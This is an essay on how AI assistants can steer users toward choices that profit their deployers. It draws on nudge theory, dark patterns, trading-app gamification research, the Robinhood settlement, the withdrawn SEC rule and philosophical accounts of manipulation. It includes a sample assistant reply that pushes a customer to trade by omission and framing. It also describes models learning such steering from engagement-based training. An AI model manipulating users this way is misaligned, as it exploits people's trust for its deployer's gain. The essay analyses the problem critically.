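# When an AI assistant's nudges serve its deployer instead of its user

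## What is a nudge, and whose interests can an AI assistant serve?

An AI assistant is a program that advises people, or acts for them, through conversation. People ask assistants which laptop to buy, how to word a complaint, whether a rash needs a doctor and what to do with their savings. The company that offers an assistant often earns more from some answers than from others, and the user usually cannot see which. This problem is older than AI assistants, and economists, interface designers and regulators developed most of the terms for it while studying cafeterias, shopping websites and brokers.

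### Choice architecture and nudges

In *Nudge*, the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) use *choice architect* to mean anyone who organises the context in which other people decide, such as a doctor who describes the available treatments or an official who lays out a ballot paper. *Choice architecture* is what that person arranges, including the order of the options, their wording, and the default, which is what happens if the chooser does nothing. A *nudge* is any feature of that arrangement that predictably shifts behaviour while leaving every option open and economic incentives largely unchanged. It must also be cheap and easy to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level is a nudge, but banning junk food removes an option and taxing sweets changes incentives, so neither counts.

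Their standard example is an imaginary school cafeteria, where the director of food services discovers that what the children eat depends on where the food stands. *Choice Architecture* (2012), a later chapter that Thaler and Sunstein wrote with John Balz, gives the favoured spots as the two ends of the line and the shelf at eye level. The director has to put the food somewhere, so she cannot avoid influencing what the children eat. She could arrange it for their health. She could arrange it at random, but then the children at some schools would eat worse than those at others, and Thaler (2008) said in a talk, *Libertarian Paternalism*, that nobody would find anything in a randomly ordered cafeteria. Or she could try to reproduce what the children would pick on their own, but what they pick depends on the order, so they have no preference independent of the order for her to copy.

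The cafeteria director could also give the best spots to the suppliers who offer the largest bribes, or maximise profit. Thaler and Sunstein dismiss the first option because their director is honest, and question the second because she works for a school district. But a company that runs an assistant answers to its owners, and selling the best spots is ordinary business. Both options are therefore realistic for a commercial assistant.

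Small details have large effects partly because many people take whatever option requires the least effort, and a default can also look like a recommendation. The 2012 chapter uses software installers to show that the same mechanism can serve the user or the supplier. A pre-ticked box for the regular installation helps most users, who would struggle with the custom one, while a pre-ticked box that signs them up for promotional email helps the supplier. Refusing to set a default also has effects. Illinois requires drivers who renew a licence to say whether they want to be organ donors, and 60 percent sign up, against a national average of 38 percent. That compares one state with a whole country, so the question may not account for the whole gap.

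Any reply to a request for advice has an order, an emphasis and some omissions, so the assistant's influence on a user's choice is not much of a complaint by itself. A complaint worth making has to be about which arrangement the company chose and whom the company meant it to benefit.

### Dark patterns

According to *Dark Patterns at Scale* (2019), the designer Harry Brignull coined the term *dark pattern* in 2010 for tricks in websites and apps that get people to buy or sign up for things they did not mean to. Scholars have not settled on a definition, but a workable one is an interface design that leads users to act for the provider's benefit in ways they did not intend or would not prefer. *Regulating Dark Patterns* (2023) starts from the European Union's Digital Services Act, which covers practices on online platforms that materially distort or impair people's ability to make autonomous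 and informed choices, "either on purpose or in effect". The paper narrows this definition on the ground that not every design that hinders an informed choice counts as a dark pattern. The words "or in effect" matter for AI because a model can develop a habit in training that nobody at the company intended.

Amazon's Prime subscription is a recent example. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, alleged that Amazon had deceived tens of millions of people into enrolling and then made it hard to cancel. According to Digital Commerce 360 (2025), one button for declining the offer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping", and customers had to go through a confusing multi-step process called "Iliad" to cancel. In September 2025, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the case, while maintaining that it had always followed the law (Smith, 2025, *Amazon to pay $2.5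 billion, one of the largest FTC settlements*).

The cancellation maze doesn't meet the definition of a nudge because avoiding it takes too much time and effort. The button does meet it, because users can decline the offer with one click, and the design removes no options and changes no prices. The problem with the button is its wording, which describes turning down a paid subscription as turning down something free. "Nudge" names a mechanism, so a harmful design can still be a nudge, and deciding what makes an influence wrong requires separate moral tests.

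The FTC's 2022 report *Bringing Dark Patterns to Light* describes comparison-shopping sites that claim to be neutral but rank companies by how much those companies pay. This tactic is especially close to a paid recommendation from a chatbot, which would give the user a single friendly paragraph of advice instead of a ranked list.

### Who has a stake, and how the money comes in

Consider a brokerage whose app includes an assistant. The brokerage earns a fee each time a customer buys or sells. A customer types: "Should I sell my index fund?" (An index fund holds the shares that make up a market index, usually at low cost, and many people keep one for decades.)

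Up to four parties have a stake in the reply. The customer is the *user*. The brokerage is the *deployer*, the company that puts the assistant in front of users and sets its instructions. It probably rents the underlying model from a *model developer*. There may also be a *paying third party*, such as a fund company that pays the brokerage to promote its products. A product promoted for payment is a *sponsored option*.

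One company can hold several of these roles. OpenAI both trains and runs ChatGPT, but it is only the developer when another business builds a product on its models. The roles can also change during a visit. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* a test of "Sponsored Agents", in which a user clicks on an ad in ChatGPT and starts a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors.

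Deployers earn from conversations in several ways, and each has its own point of friction with the user.

| Source of gain | What increases it | Where the user's interest may differ |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription | Renewals and upgrades | The user may no longer need the service |
| Advertising | More ads seen and clicked | The best product may not advertise, or the user may need none |
| Commission | More purchases, and dearer ones | A cheaper product may do |
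| Fees on trades | More buying and selling | Holding may be wiser |
| Longer use | More and longer conversations | A short answer may be enough |

Deployers earn money from longer use only indirectly, through more room for ads, more chances to sell or a stronger habit in the user. Longer use can even cost a deployer money if it charges a flat monthly fee, because every reply uses computing power. Incentives therefore vary between companies, and sometimes between the free and paid versions of one product.

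OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) lists advertising as a source of revenue alongside consumer subscriptions, products for businesses and usage fees from developers. By the end of August 2026, less than 200 days after launch, ChatGPT's ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year. In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported more than 100,000 advertisers to date and more than 1.2 billion weekly users.

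Advertisers are paying in large part for timing. In *Pagsubok ng mga ad sa ChatGPT* (the Filipino edition of its February 2026 announcement of the ad test), OpenAI observed that people often use ChatGPT when they are "working toward a decision". The company matches ads to the topic of the conversation, past chats and earlier reactions to ads. It promised that ads would be labeled and kept separate from answers, that they would not influence what ChatGPT recommends, and that advertisers would never see the chats. The test covered adults on the free and low-cost "Go" tiers, while more expensive plans remained ad-free. If OpenAI keeps these promises, advertisers cannot pay to have ChatGPT recommend their products. However, longer conversations would still leave room for more ads, and labeling the ads does not reduce the incentive to prolong conversations.

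This kind of incentive is a *conflict of interest*, because the deployer gains from an answer that may not be the best one for the user. A deployer can have a conflict of interest without having done anything wrong. New America's *Alexa, What Is a Conflict of Interest?* (2019) compares digital assistants to financial firms that both give advice and run a brokerage. It points out that competition between such firms does not remove the conflict, since each firm still has it.

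The conflict might lead an assistant to *steer* a user, which means influencing the user's choice differently than it would if the deployer had no stake in the outcome. Steering is hard to establish from one conversation because we would have to know what the assistant would have done without that stake.

### Three places to shape an assistant

A deployer that wanted to bias the answer about the index fund could do so through training, the system prompt or the interface around the conversation.

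Training comes first. The developer starts with a model that has learned to continue text from a vast body of writing, and teaches it which continuations to prefer. People rate sample answers or pick the better of two. The developer uses these judgements to train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict how people would rate a new answer. The assistant then produces many answers, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes answers like those that scored well more likely. The assistant can therefore learn to encourage trading without anyone writing a rule for it, if answers that encourage trading score well. A company can base the scores on expert judgement of quality, on an *engagement signal*, such as whether the user replies again or returns the next day, or on a *satisfaction signal*, such as a thumbs-up.

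The *system prompt* is a set of instructions, written in ordinary prose, that the deployer places before every conversation, usually out of the user's sight. A brokerage could write "keep answers short and never guarantee a return", and in the next line "when a customer is unsure about a holding, suggest alternatives from our featured list". Such instructions cost almost nothing to add and take effect at once. Even a deployer that rents its model and has no say in how the developer trained it can use them.

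A deployer can also nudge users through the interface, which includes the buttons under the answer, the suggested follow-up questions, the notifications that bring a customer back, and the list of products the assistant can look up. The older dark patterns all belong in this category. A brokerage could leave the model unchanged, write a faultless system prompt, and still put a large "Sell now" button beneath a balanced reply.

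### What conversation adds to a page

An assistant learns about its user before presenting options, whereas a web page shows its options to anyone who visits. Martino Banchio, an economist at Bocconi University, gives the example of someone who asks for a restaurant and is asked whether they want meat or fish, whether they prefer somewhere elegant or informal, and what their budget is. Each question is reasonable, but together they settle most of the choice. Drawing on a study with colleagues from Stanford and Reddit, Banchio locates the assistant's power in which questions it asks, which options it presents, and in what order. This process works very well when the company and the user want the same thing. When the company earns money from advertising or from the time users spend, the same process can serve the company instead of the user.

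Banchio also sees a limit to this power, because the user makes the final decision and the assistant has incomplete information about what the user wants. A waiter who always suggests the most expensive dish first will persuade some diners and lose the rest. According to Banchio, an assistant does better by varying its questions and recommendations. He is therefore cautious about demands for full algorithmic transparency, since a fully predictable system would work less well. But if a self-interested assistant does best by varying its approach, customers who compare their conversations may find no pattern.

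The answers to those questions also let an assistant fit its wording to the person. It can recommend the same trade by talking about safety to a customer who has mentioned being nervous about the market, and about missed opportunities to one who has mentioned a neighbour's gains. The assistant also often recommends only one option. Diners in the cafeteria can still see the carrots at the far end of the line, but a customer won't notice that the assistant has left out a fund unless they already know about it.

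The customer may also take the assistant for an impartial adviser. It talks like one, and it may have helped the customer with a cover letter a few hours before talking about money. The New America essay describes an imagined assistant that plays a man his favourite band after a difficult phone call and then, as his mood lifts, offers to schedule a test drive for a car. The concern is that the assistant acts as both companion and sales associate. The scene was speculation in 2019, and how far people trust such advice, or notice bias in it, has to be tested in experiments.

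### Two replies from the brokerage's assistant

If the customer with the index fund gives no reason for asking, a helpful reply might be: "That depends on what the money is for. If you won't need it for many years and your plans haven't changed, a fall in the market isn't in itself a reason to sell, and doing nothing is a good option. If you'll need it soon, or the fund makes up more of your savings than you're comfortable with, selling some could make sense. It's worth checking the tax and any fees first. When do you expect to need the money?"

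A reply that serves the broker might read: "Good time to ask! Markets have been moving a lot, and many investors are reviewing their holdings. You could sell now and move into something with more potential. Here are three funds that are popular with our customers this week. Shall I set up the switch for you?"

Every statement in the second reply could be true. The reply meets the definition of a nudge because it forbids nothing and the customer can decline with one word. It works by omission, since the assistant neither asks what the money is for nor lists keeping the fund as an option. The closing question makes a trade the easiest next step. If the customer agrees, the brokerage collects one fee on the sale and another on the purchase. Trading apps were already using notifications and game-like features to prompt customers to trade before any assistant could hold this conversation.

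An assistant isn't necessarily steering a customer just because the brokerage earns a fee when the customer follows its advice. A customer who needs the money for a house deposit in two months may be right to sell, and an assistant that says so is giving good advice even though the brokerage profits. At a firm that makes its money from annual charges on the funds its customers hold, "stay invested" is the profitable answer, so a calm, patient reply could be the biased one. To tell whether the assistant is steering, one would have to know what it would have told the same customer if the firm earned nothing either way.

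## What happened when trading apps steered their customers?

A broker that charges no commission can still earn money whenever its customers trade. In the United States, it can send their orders to a large trading firm, which fills the orders and pays the broker for them (*payment for order flow*). Orders for options, which are contracts to buy or sell a share at a fixed price by a fixed date, usually earn the broker more than orders for shares. The broker can also earn interest by lending customers money to buy more than their cash covers (*margin lending*). Trading apps in Britain earn money from trading fees, subscriptions and interest on customers' cash, according to the British regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).

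Robinhood, an American broker founded in 2013, was the first to offer commission-free trading through a simple phone app. Its median customer was about 31 and had roughly $240 in the account, and about half had never invested before. A yearly fee of 1 percent on such an account would bring in $2.40, so the company had good reason to prefer customers who traded often. In early 2020, for every dollar in the average account, Robinhood customers traded nine times as many shares as customers of E-Trade and 40 times as many as customers of Charles Schwab, two older brokers.

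### Confetti, scratch cards and lists

Regulators call the features that trading apps use to influence customers *digital engagement practices*. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) included features that engage investors unintentionally, so the term applies regardless of a firm's motives. *Gamification*, the use of game elements such as points and badges, is one kind.

The Massachusetts Securities Division's *Consent Order* (2024), which settled a case against Robinhood, describes many of the app's features. Confetti fell down the screen after a customer's first trade. New customers received a free share and rubbed the screen, as if scratching a lottery ticket, to find out which one. The app mentioned Microsoft, Visa and Apple, although few people would get shares in those companies. Customers waiting for early access to another product could move up the queue by tapping a picture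 of a debit card, up to 1,000 times a day.

Some customers who had just put money into their accounts received a notification that began "Top Movers: Choosing stocks is hard." It led to a list of the shares whose prices had changed most. Another notification sent undecided customers to a list of the 100 most popular shares on Robinhood. These notifications are closer to advice than the confetti is, because they suggested where to look to people who had money but no plan. But customers can't tell from a share's popularity or a sudden change in its price whether it suits them.

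A firm could also use the same techniques to get customers to diversify or to read about risk.

### Effects on trading

*Digital Engagement Practices in Retail Investing* (2022), by the Ontario Securities Commission and the Behavioural Insights Team, a research consultancy, reports a randomised trial with 2,430 Canadians. Each participant got $10,000 in play money to divide among six invented shares, whose prices followed those of real, small technology companies. They could trade again in each of seven simulated weeks. Participants earned about a dollar for taking part and up to $1.70 more depending on their final balance, which gave them a reason to trade carefully.

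One group received 100 points for every purchase or sale. Since 1,200 points were worth one cent, someone who traded every share every week would have earned about eight cents. This group made 39 percent more trades than a control group without such features. Another group saw a list of the three most-traded shares each week. They didn't trade more often than the control group, but the listed shares made up 50 percent of the value they traded, compared with 44 percent for the control group.

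The OSC (2024) then tested social features on more than 3,500 people. Participants who could copy the trades of a "high performing" investor traded 18 percent more in the promoted shares, according to Lexpert's *Ontario Securities Commission report examines impact of gamification on investor behaviour*.

Unlike the 2022 trial, in which trading was free, the experiment in *Digital engagement practices* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2024) charged participants 2 percent for each trade after their first allocation. The researchers gave 9,140 people in Britain 50 pence each, displayed as 10,000 experimental pounds, to invest in six companies' shares and three funds. After the first allocation, participants had five minutes in which they could keep trading or switch to copying out short codes for a penny per code. Prices moved unpredictably around the same average growth rate. The best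 strategy was to invest everything at the start, never trade again and copy codes.

The control group averaged 13.6 trades. Four other groups each saw one extra feature:

| Feature | Number of trades | Shares bought | Proportion of trades in the riskiest investments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices flashing red and green | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| Pop-up notifications every 15 seconds | Up 11% | Up 8% | Up 3.5 percentage points |
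| Leaderboard of top traders | No clear change | Up 6% | No clear change |
| Points and a £10 prize draw | Up 12% | Up 7% | Up 2 percentage points |

A typical notification said that "Company F" had made recent gains and asked whether it was time to buy or sell. Past gains didn't predict future ones in this experiment, so the message wasn't useful information. The prize draw was worth about a tenth of a penny to each participant. The notifications mentioned only medium-risk and high-risk investments, which may explain why trading shifted towards riskier investments. Risky trades also became more common with points, even though the points didn't favour any particular investment.

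All four features drew participants away from the code-copying task, which they completed 8 to 25 percent less often. None of the features led them to open the pages on risk and past performance more often, and flashing prices led them to open those pages 10 percent less often. Participants with low financial literacy reacted more strongly than others to the flashing prices and the leaderboard.

Points had a much smaller effect here than in Ontario, and Gathergood and colleagues suggest the fee may be the reason. Both trials involved tiny sums and lasted minutes, so neither shows how much a real app changes trading over a year. Gathergood and colleagues also cite a 2022 study of real accounts by Moss, which found that notifications about price moves of 5 percent raised trading on Robinhood by 25 percent immediately afterwards.

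In *Attention-Induced Trading and Returns*, Barber, Huang and colleagues (2021) compared Robinhood customers with other small investors to isolate the effect of the app's "Top Mover" list. They used data on how many Robinhood customers held each share between May 2018 and August 2020. The list ranked shares by the size of the day's price change in either direction, so it showed large losers alongside large gainers. Many other websites list the two separately and display the gainers more prominently. Robinhood customers bought both kinds heavily, while other small investors preferred the gainers.

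The list also left out companies with a market value below $300 million. Barber and colleagues compared companies just above that cutoff with companies just below it whose prices had moved by similar amounts. Robinhood customers were more likely to buy the ones just above. The two groups should otherwise be much alike, so this is good evidence that the list itself caused people to buy.

### Effects on returns

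The evidence that these features made customers poorer is weaker. In the Ontario trial, all three groups ended with similar balances, but trading had no fees and lasted only one session. The British trial also found no difference in returns between groups. Each additional trade was associated with a return about 0.1 percentage points lower, so the 1.5 extra trades in the notification group would have lowered returns by roughly 0.15 points. The experiment could not have detected a loss that small because returns varied too much from person to person, with a standard deviation of 28.6 points.

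Regulators who worry about frequent trading often rely on older work. Brad Barber and Terrance Odean, who also co-wrote the Robinhood paper, studied households at a large discount broker between 1991 and 1996 and found that those who traded most earned lower returns. Brokers charged substantial commissions then, and Gathergood and colleagues consider it an open question how strong the relationship remains on apps with low commissions.

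Barber and colleagues found that shares did poorly after Robinhood customers rushed into them. They looked at the shares with the largest daily jumps in the number of customers holding them, about ten a day. Over the next 20 trading days, these shares returned 4.7 percent less than standard models would predict. In the 45 most extreme cases, where the number of holders rose by at least 750 percent in a day, the shortfall was 19.6 percent.

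The 4.7 percent loss should not be attributed to the list alone. When Barber and colleagues identified the same number of rushes among small investors in general, 73 percent matched those on Robinhood, so much of the attention probably came from news and online forums. Buying into a rush was expensive, but most of what Robinhood customers owned did not come from rushes, and the researchers found that customers as a whole did not reliably do worse than the usual benchmarks.

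A later FCA study, *Playing the market* (Gathergood, Gilchrist and colleagues, 2025), used real trading records from several British apps and sorted the apps by how many engagement features they had. The median customer of an app with five or more features made seven times as many trades as the median customer of an app with at most one. Customers of the feature-heavy apps also earned lower returns. After adjusting for demographic differences, they were 4.8 percentage points more likely to have losses of more than 2 percent of their income.

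But nearly all of the lower returns came from cryptoassets and *contracts for difference*, which are bets on an asset's price that don't involve owning it. Only the feature-heavy apps in the sample offered these products. The features may have encouraged people to buy them, or the apps may have attracted people who wanted them anyway. Gathergood and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right, and they do not claim that the features caused the losses.

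The experiments show that some engagement features increase trading, which is what a broker paid per order would want. The evidence that these features hurt returns is limited to a plausible mechanism and a worrying correlation. None of the studies tested what a broker would have built if it earned nothing from trades. It might have built similar features, since apps for learning languages and recording runs also use game features to keep people coming back.

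### The Massachusetts case

Massachusetts regulators filed a complaint against Robinhood in December 2020, accusing it of using aggressive tactics to attract inexperienced investors and gamification to encourage continuous use. The state's *fiduciary rule* requires brokers to act in their customers' best interest regardless of their own financial gain. Robinhood sued to block the case, but the state's highest court upheld the rule, and the case went ahead in August 2023. Robinhood then settled (Atwood, 2024).

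In January 2024 Robinhood agreed to pay $7.5 million, which also covered a separate investigation into a 2021 data breach. The company admitted the facts about the breach but neither admitted nor denied those about the app.

According to the order, over 200 customers who reported no investment experience averaged at least five trades a day, and 25 of them made a total of 125,790 trades. These customers were a small minority, since Robinhood had about 487,000 accounts in Massachusetts shortly before the first complaint. The order does not show that confetti or notifications caused the heavy trading.

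The legal complaint about the features was also narrower than the publicity suggested. Massachusetts faulted Robinhood for lacking procedures to supervise its features in a way that protected customers. According to a statement quoted in InvestmentNews' *Robinhood to pay $7.5M to settle Massachusetts charges*, the order did not find that the features themselves broke the rules or harmed customers' behaviour. Better Markets, an advocacy group for stricter financial regulation, nevertheless called the settlement a major victory for investors.

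Robinhood had dropped the confetti and scratch cards in spring 2021, and by January 2022 it had also dropped the notifications that took customers to the two lists. The settlement barred it from bringing any of them back for Massachusetts customers. It also required Robinhood to remove emojis from the steps of a transaction and hire an independent consultant to review how it used lists and other features with inexperienced customers.

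Robinhood could keep the lists if it disclosed that they reflected its own data and not the whole market. This is odd, because there is good evidence that lists change what people buy, whereas the evidence on confetti is mixed. Gathergood and colleagues describe one experiment in which confetti and encouraging messages had no effect on risk-taking, and another in which celebratory messages and badges were associated with a 5.2 percent rise in trading volume. Confetti was easier to ban because it had no informational purpose.

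### The SEC's proposal

A settlement over one company's features doesn't establish what other companies may build, but in July 2023 the SEC proposed a general rule for brokers and investment advisers. The proposal, *Conflicts of Interest Associated With the Use of Predictive Data Analytics* (2023), begins with firms' incentives. For instance, an adviser paid a percentage of the assets it manages gains when clients move their savings to it, even if they take them out of a retirement plan that serves them well. Such conflicts were familiar, but the SEC argued that software could spread their effects faster and to many more investors.

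The rule would have worked through three definitions.

- A *covered technology* was any algorithm, model or similar method that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes".
- An *investor interaction* was any communication with an investor, including simply providing information, as well as managing the investor's account. Purely administrative support and communication required by law did not count.
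- A *conflict of interest* existed whenever a firm used a covered technology that took into consideration an interest of the firm or its staff.

A firm would have had to check each covered technology that it used with investors, or might foreseeably use, for conflicts of interest. This would have included testing the technology before launch, before any major change and periodically afterwards. The firm would then have had to decide whether each conflict put its interests ahead of the investor's and, if so, promptly eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect. It would not have had to remove conflicts that put no one at a disadvantage. The rule would also have exempted conflicts that existed only because a firm wanted to attract new accounts.

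Firms would have had to write down their procedures and review them every year. They would also have had to keep records of the tests and of each time they altered, overrode or switched off a covered technology, and why. Brokers would have had to keep these records for at least six years.

The SEC listed large language models among the technologies it meant to cover. The brokerage whose assistant tells a customer to sell an index fund and pick from three popular alternatives would have been using a covered technology, because the model guides investment decisions. The conversation would have counted as an investor interaction even if the brokerage called it general information. An instruction to suggest featured funds that pay the brokerage would have created a conflict of interest, and the brokerage would have had to test how the instruction affected the assistant's replies before any customer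 used it. If the replies favoured the brokerage over the customer, the brokerage could have deleted the instruction or perhaps found a way to keep it from affecting the advice.

The SEC was concerned with technology that put firms' interests ahead of their customers', "intentionally or unintentionally", so nobody would have had to prove that the brokerage meant to harm its customers.

### Objections and withdrawal

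The definitions were very broad. Read literally, "covered technology" would include a spreadsheet that forecasts returns, and any such tool that took account of the firm's profit would create a conflict, whether or not a customer lost anything. Firms would have had to fix only harmful conflicts, but to find those they would have had to screen all their tools. *To Bot or Not to Bot*, a law journal article, called this screening onerous and sometimes impractical. The US Chamber of Commerce and trade groups for brokers, advisers and investment funds also strongly criticised the proposal. Better Markets and the association of state securities regulators supported it, though the association wanted changes.

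Apart from the dispute over cost, many critics wanted firms to be able to disclose a conflict instead of removing its effect. *Investor Advisory Committee recommends scaling down SEC's predictive analytics proposal* (Powell, 2024) reports that the SEC's own advisory committee split over this in March 2024. A majority wanted the SEC to limit the rule to the risks of predictive analytics and AI, keep the existing definition of a conflict, and focus more on disclosure. Firms would have had to mitigate or eliminate a conflict only where disclosure was inadequate. Paul Roye, a former fund company lawyer on the committee, said these changes would avoid hindering useful new technology.

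Two members could not support the recommendation. Cristina Martin Firvida, the SEC's Investor Advocate, argued that if the rule covered only exceptionally complex and opaque technologies, disclosure alone should not be enough for them. Leslie Van Buskirk, a Wisconsin regulator, worried about losing the proposal's main benefit, making firms deal with conflicts as early as possible.

Martin Firvida's argument is hard to rebut. A customer can make some use of knowing that a broker earns a commission on a particular fund. It is much less clear how they could use a notice that a model may have learned to favour trading, when the firm itself might not know which conversations this affects. The case for narrower definitions is stronger, because a rule that treats spreadsheets like persuasive chatbots wastes effort on the spreadsheets. The SEC could have narrowed the definitions and kept the duty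 to neutralise harmful conflicts.

On 12 June 2025, under a new administration, the SEC withdrew the proposal along with 13 others (*Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). It said it did not intend to issue final rules on any of them and would issue a new proposal if it later decided to act. The law firm Proskauer thought the spread of AI tools might eventually lead the SEC to act, though probably with a rule of very different scope and cost.

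### The rules that remain

American investment advisers still owe their clients a fiduciary duty, and under *Regulation Best Interest*, which the SEC adopted in 2019, brokers must act in a retail customer's best interest when recommending an investment or strategy. Gary Gensler, who chaired the SEC when it made the proposal, said that even these rules do not let firms address conflicts through disclosure alone. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, said in a 2020 report on AI that firms should supervise how the technology handles recommendations and conflicts.

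Brokers' obligations depend largely on what counts as a recommendation. A list of popular shares may not count, and a confetti animation almost certainly doesn't. The advisory committee asked the SEC to clarify the term, and the OSC had already urged regulators to consider whether some engagement features resemble recommendations. The withdrawn rule would have made the definition less important because it covered any interaction with an investor.

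Britain has a broader standard that applies whether or not a firm recommends anything. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023 for products on sale, financial firms must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm and help retail customers pursue their financial objectives. The FCA expects them not to design features that exploit customers' behavioural biases. In a review of trading apps that accompanied its 2025 study, the FCA found that all the firms knew they should use features such as notifications responsibly, but some did not adequately check whether customers understood high-risk investments.

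Other regulators, including the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and the international body IOSCO, have raised concerns about the design of trading apps. After the OSC's second trial, its *Gamification Revisited* encouraged authorities to collect data from firms, and firms to run experiments on their own apps. Such experiments would be easy to run, since an app can show a feature to half of its customers and compare their behavior with that of the other half.

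### From the app to the conversation

A chat assistant can do much of what these features did, such as bringing up a price movement, as a notification does, or mentioning which funds are popular this week, as a list does. The Ontario researchers considered a message such as "80% of investors like you are buying ACME" and expected it to influence people at least as much as a list of top-traded shares. They found no trading app that did this, and thought Canadian rules might forbid it on apps that only carry out orders. An assistant that knows each customer's age, savings and worries could tailor such a message to them.

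The percentages from the trials don't apply to chatbots, because a paragraph of advice is a very different influence from points worth a fraction of a cent. Only experiments with chatbots can measure how much their advice changes which fund people choose. Customers might resist a suggestion they can question, or they might trust it more than they would a pop-up.

Regulators would also find it harder to detect steering by an AI assistant. Massachusetts could describe Robinhood's confetti in a sentence and order the company to stop using it. The Top Mover list followed a fixed rule, so Barber and colleagues could compare companies above and below its $300 million cutoff. An assistant may say something different to every customer, so an investigator would need to collect many conversations.

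Conversation may be easier to regulate in one respect. A broker can argue that a list only provides information, but that argument would be hard to make when a customer asks an assistant "Should I sell my index fund?" and it proposes three replacements. That looks like a recommendation, which already triggers the duty to act in the customer's best interest. If the assistant only says that markets have been moving and asks whether the customer would like to see some options, its reply is closer to the old notification, but it could lead to the same trade.

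## What makes an influence on someone's choice wrong?

A brokerage's assistant could follow every rule about recommendations and still treat a customer badly. For example, when a customer asks about selling an index fund, it might reply that markets are moving and offer three popular funds. Something seems wrong with this reply, even if every statement in it is true. Philosophers and legal scholars have proposed several tests that might explain what is wrong, but each works poorly in some cases.

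### The customer's own judgement

In *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, Sunstein (2017) returns to the standard he and Thaler set in *Nudge*, that a nudge should make people better off by their own judgment. The standard limits paternalism because it lets a choice architect help people reach their goals but not replace those goals. Sunstein compares a good nudge to a satnav, which finds a better route than the driver would, to a destination the driver has chosen.

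Many nudges pass easily. A man with heart disease who wants to take his medicine but forgets is glad to get a text message reminding him. A smoker who has failed to quit is glad of the gruesome picture on the packet that finally gets him to stop. When Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any problem with self-control, 70 percent said they did. A reminder from a brokerage's assistant would also pass if it prompted a customer to make the monthly deposit she had been meaning to set up.

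The reply about the index fund fails if the customer had planned to leave the money alone for 20 years and later regrets switching. The reply is harder to judge if the customer had no settled view. Sunstein imagines Mary, whose default health plan is cheap and has limited cover. She likes it and keeps it. If the default had been a more expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have liked and kept that one, so a choice architect can't use her satisfaction to choose between them. Sunstein concedes that in such cases the standard only rules out options that people would dislike, and that someone has to ask directly which of the others is better for them.

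An assistant could exploit this gap. A customer who had never thought about trading may come to enjoy it, and feel grateful, after a few months of chatting with the assistant about the day's big price movements. Sunstein sees this danger and recalls the end of Orwell's *1984*, where the hero has learned to love Big Brother.

Sunstein reports a more basic objection from the economist Robert Sugden, who doubts that people have an inner rational self with stable preferences beneath their mistakes. Hausman, in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges*, likewise argues that the standard in *Nudge* conflicts with behavioural economics' own finding that people have no stable ranking of their options. Sunstein replies that in many ordinary cases people do know what they want. But where Sugden and Hausman are right, a brokerage can't excuse its assistant by claiming that the assistant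 only helped customers discover what they already wanted.

Thaler and Sunstein also endorse the *publicity principle*, which they take from the philosopher John Rawls. In their version, it bars a government from choosing a policy that it could not or would not defend publicly to its own citizens. The principle is easy to extend to companies. A brokerage would probably not want a newspaper to print its instruction to steer undecided customers towards funds that pay it. Unlike the first standard, this one doesn't depend on what customers come to like.

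The principle depends on how easily the company is embarrassed. A shameless company could answer that every shop promotes its own products. The principle also assumes that somebody chose a policy. If the assistant learned in training that talking about market movements keeps customers typing, the brokerage has no instruction to defend or hide.

### Hidden influence

Another approach is to judge an influence by how it works. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, accept that online manipulation can cost people money but see a deeper harm to *autonomy*, people's capacity to make their own decisions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their definition, "manipulation is hidden influence", and calls it especially influential. An influence is hidden in their sense if the target isn't consciously aware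 of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. Hidden influence often exploits a weakness in how people decide, such as the habit of taking the easiest step.

The brokerage's customer can see the three funds but not the instruction that put them in the reply, and has no reason to notice that the assistant never asked what the money was for. By this definition the reply is manipulative, even if all three funds do well.

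But influence can be manipulative without being hidden. The encyclopedia's examples include a teenager nagging a parent for a phone and a group pressing a friend to smoke. In both cases, everyone knows what is going on. An assistant could likewise announce that it earns a commission and then tell a customer every morning that only timid people hold index funds. The customer would know what the assistant was doing and might still give in and lose money.

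A hidden influence can also be helpful. Suppose an assistant always names the fund with the lowest charges first but never tells customers that it does. Few customers would notice, and many would save money. Susser and colleagues' definition seems to count this as manipulation. One could accept that and argue that manipulation is only wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that it always counts against an action but other reasons can outweigh it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who manipulates a friend into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. Many people would approve of what he did and still wish he had found a more honest way. It is harder to regret the ordering of the funds, since customers who learned of it would probably be pleased.

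### Leading someone astray

Noggle (1996) argues in *Manipulative Actions* that manipulation is the attempt to move a person's psychological levers, mainly belief, desire and emotion, away from their ideal settings. Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that matter for the decision at hand. Desires should match what the person thinks there is most reason to do. Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to things in proportion to their importance. The attempt doesn't have to be hidden to count as manipulation.

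In one of Noggle's examples, a couple is deciding whose family to visit for the holidays. Jill is afraid of losing her job, and Jack brings up the layoffs, without saying anything false, so that her anxiety will make her give in. The brokerage's assistant similarly makes a fact seem more important than it is when it mentions volatile markets to a customer who won't need the money for 20 years. Noggle also counts deliberately omitting relevant information, which would cover the assistant's failure to mention that the customer could keep the fund.

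Noggle's account has the advantage of not condemning every appeal to feeling. On this view, it isn't manipulation to describe famine victims vividly so that someone gives their suffering its proper weight, or to give a vivid warning about panic selling to a customer who is about to panic.

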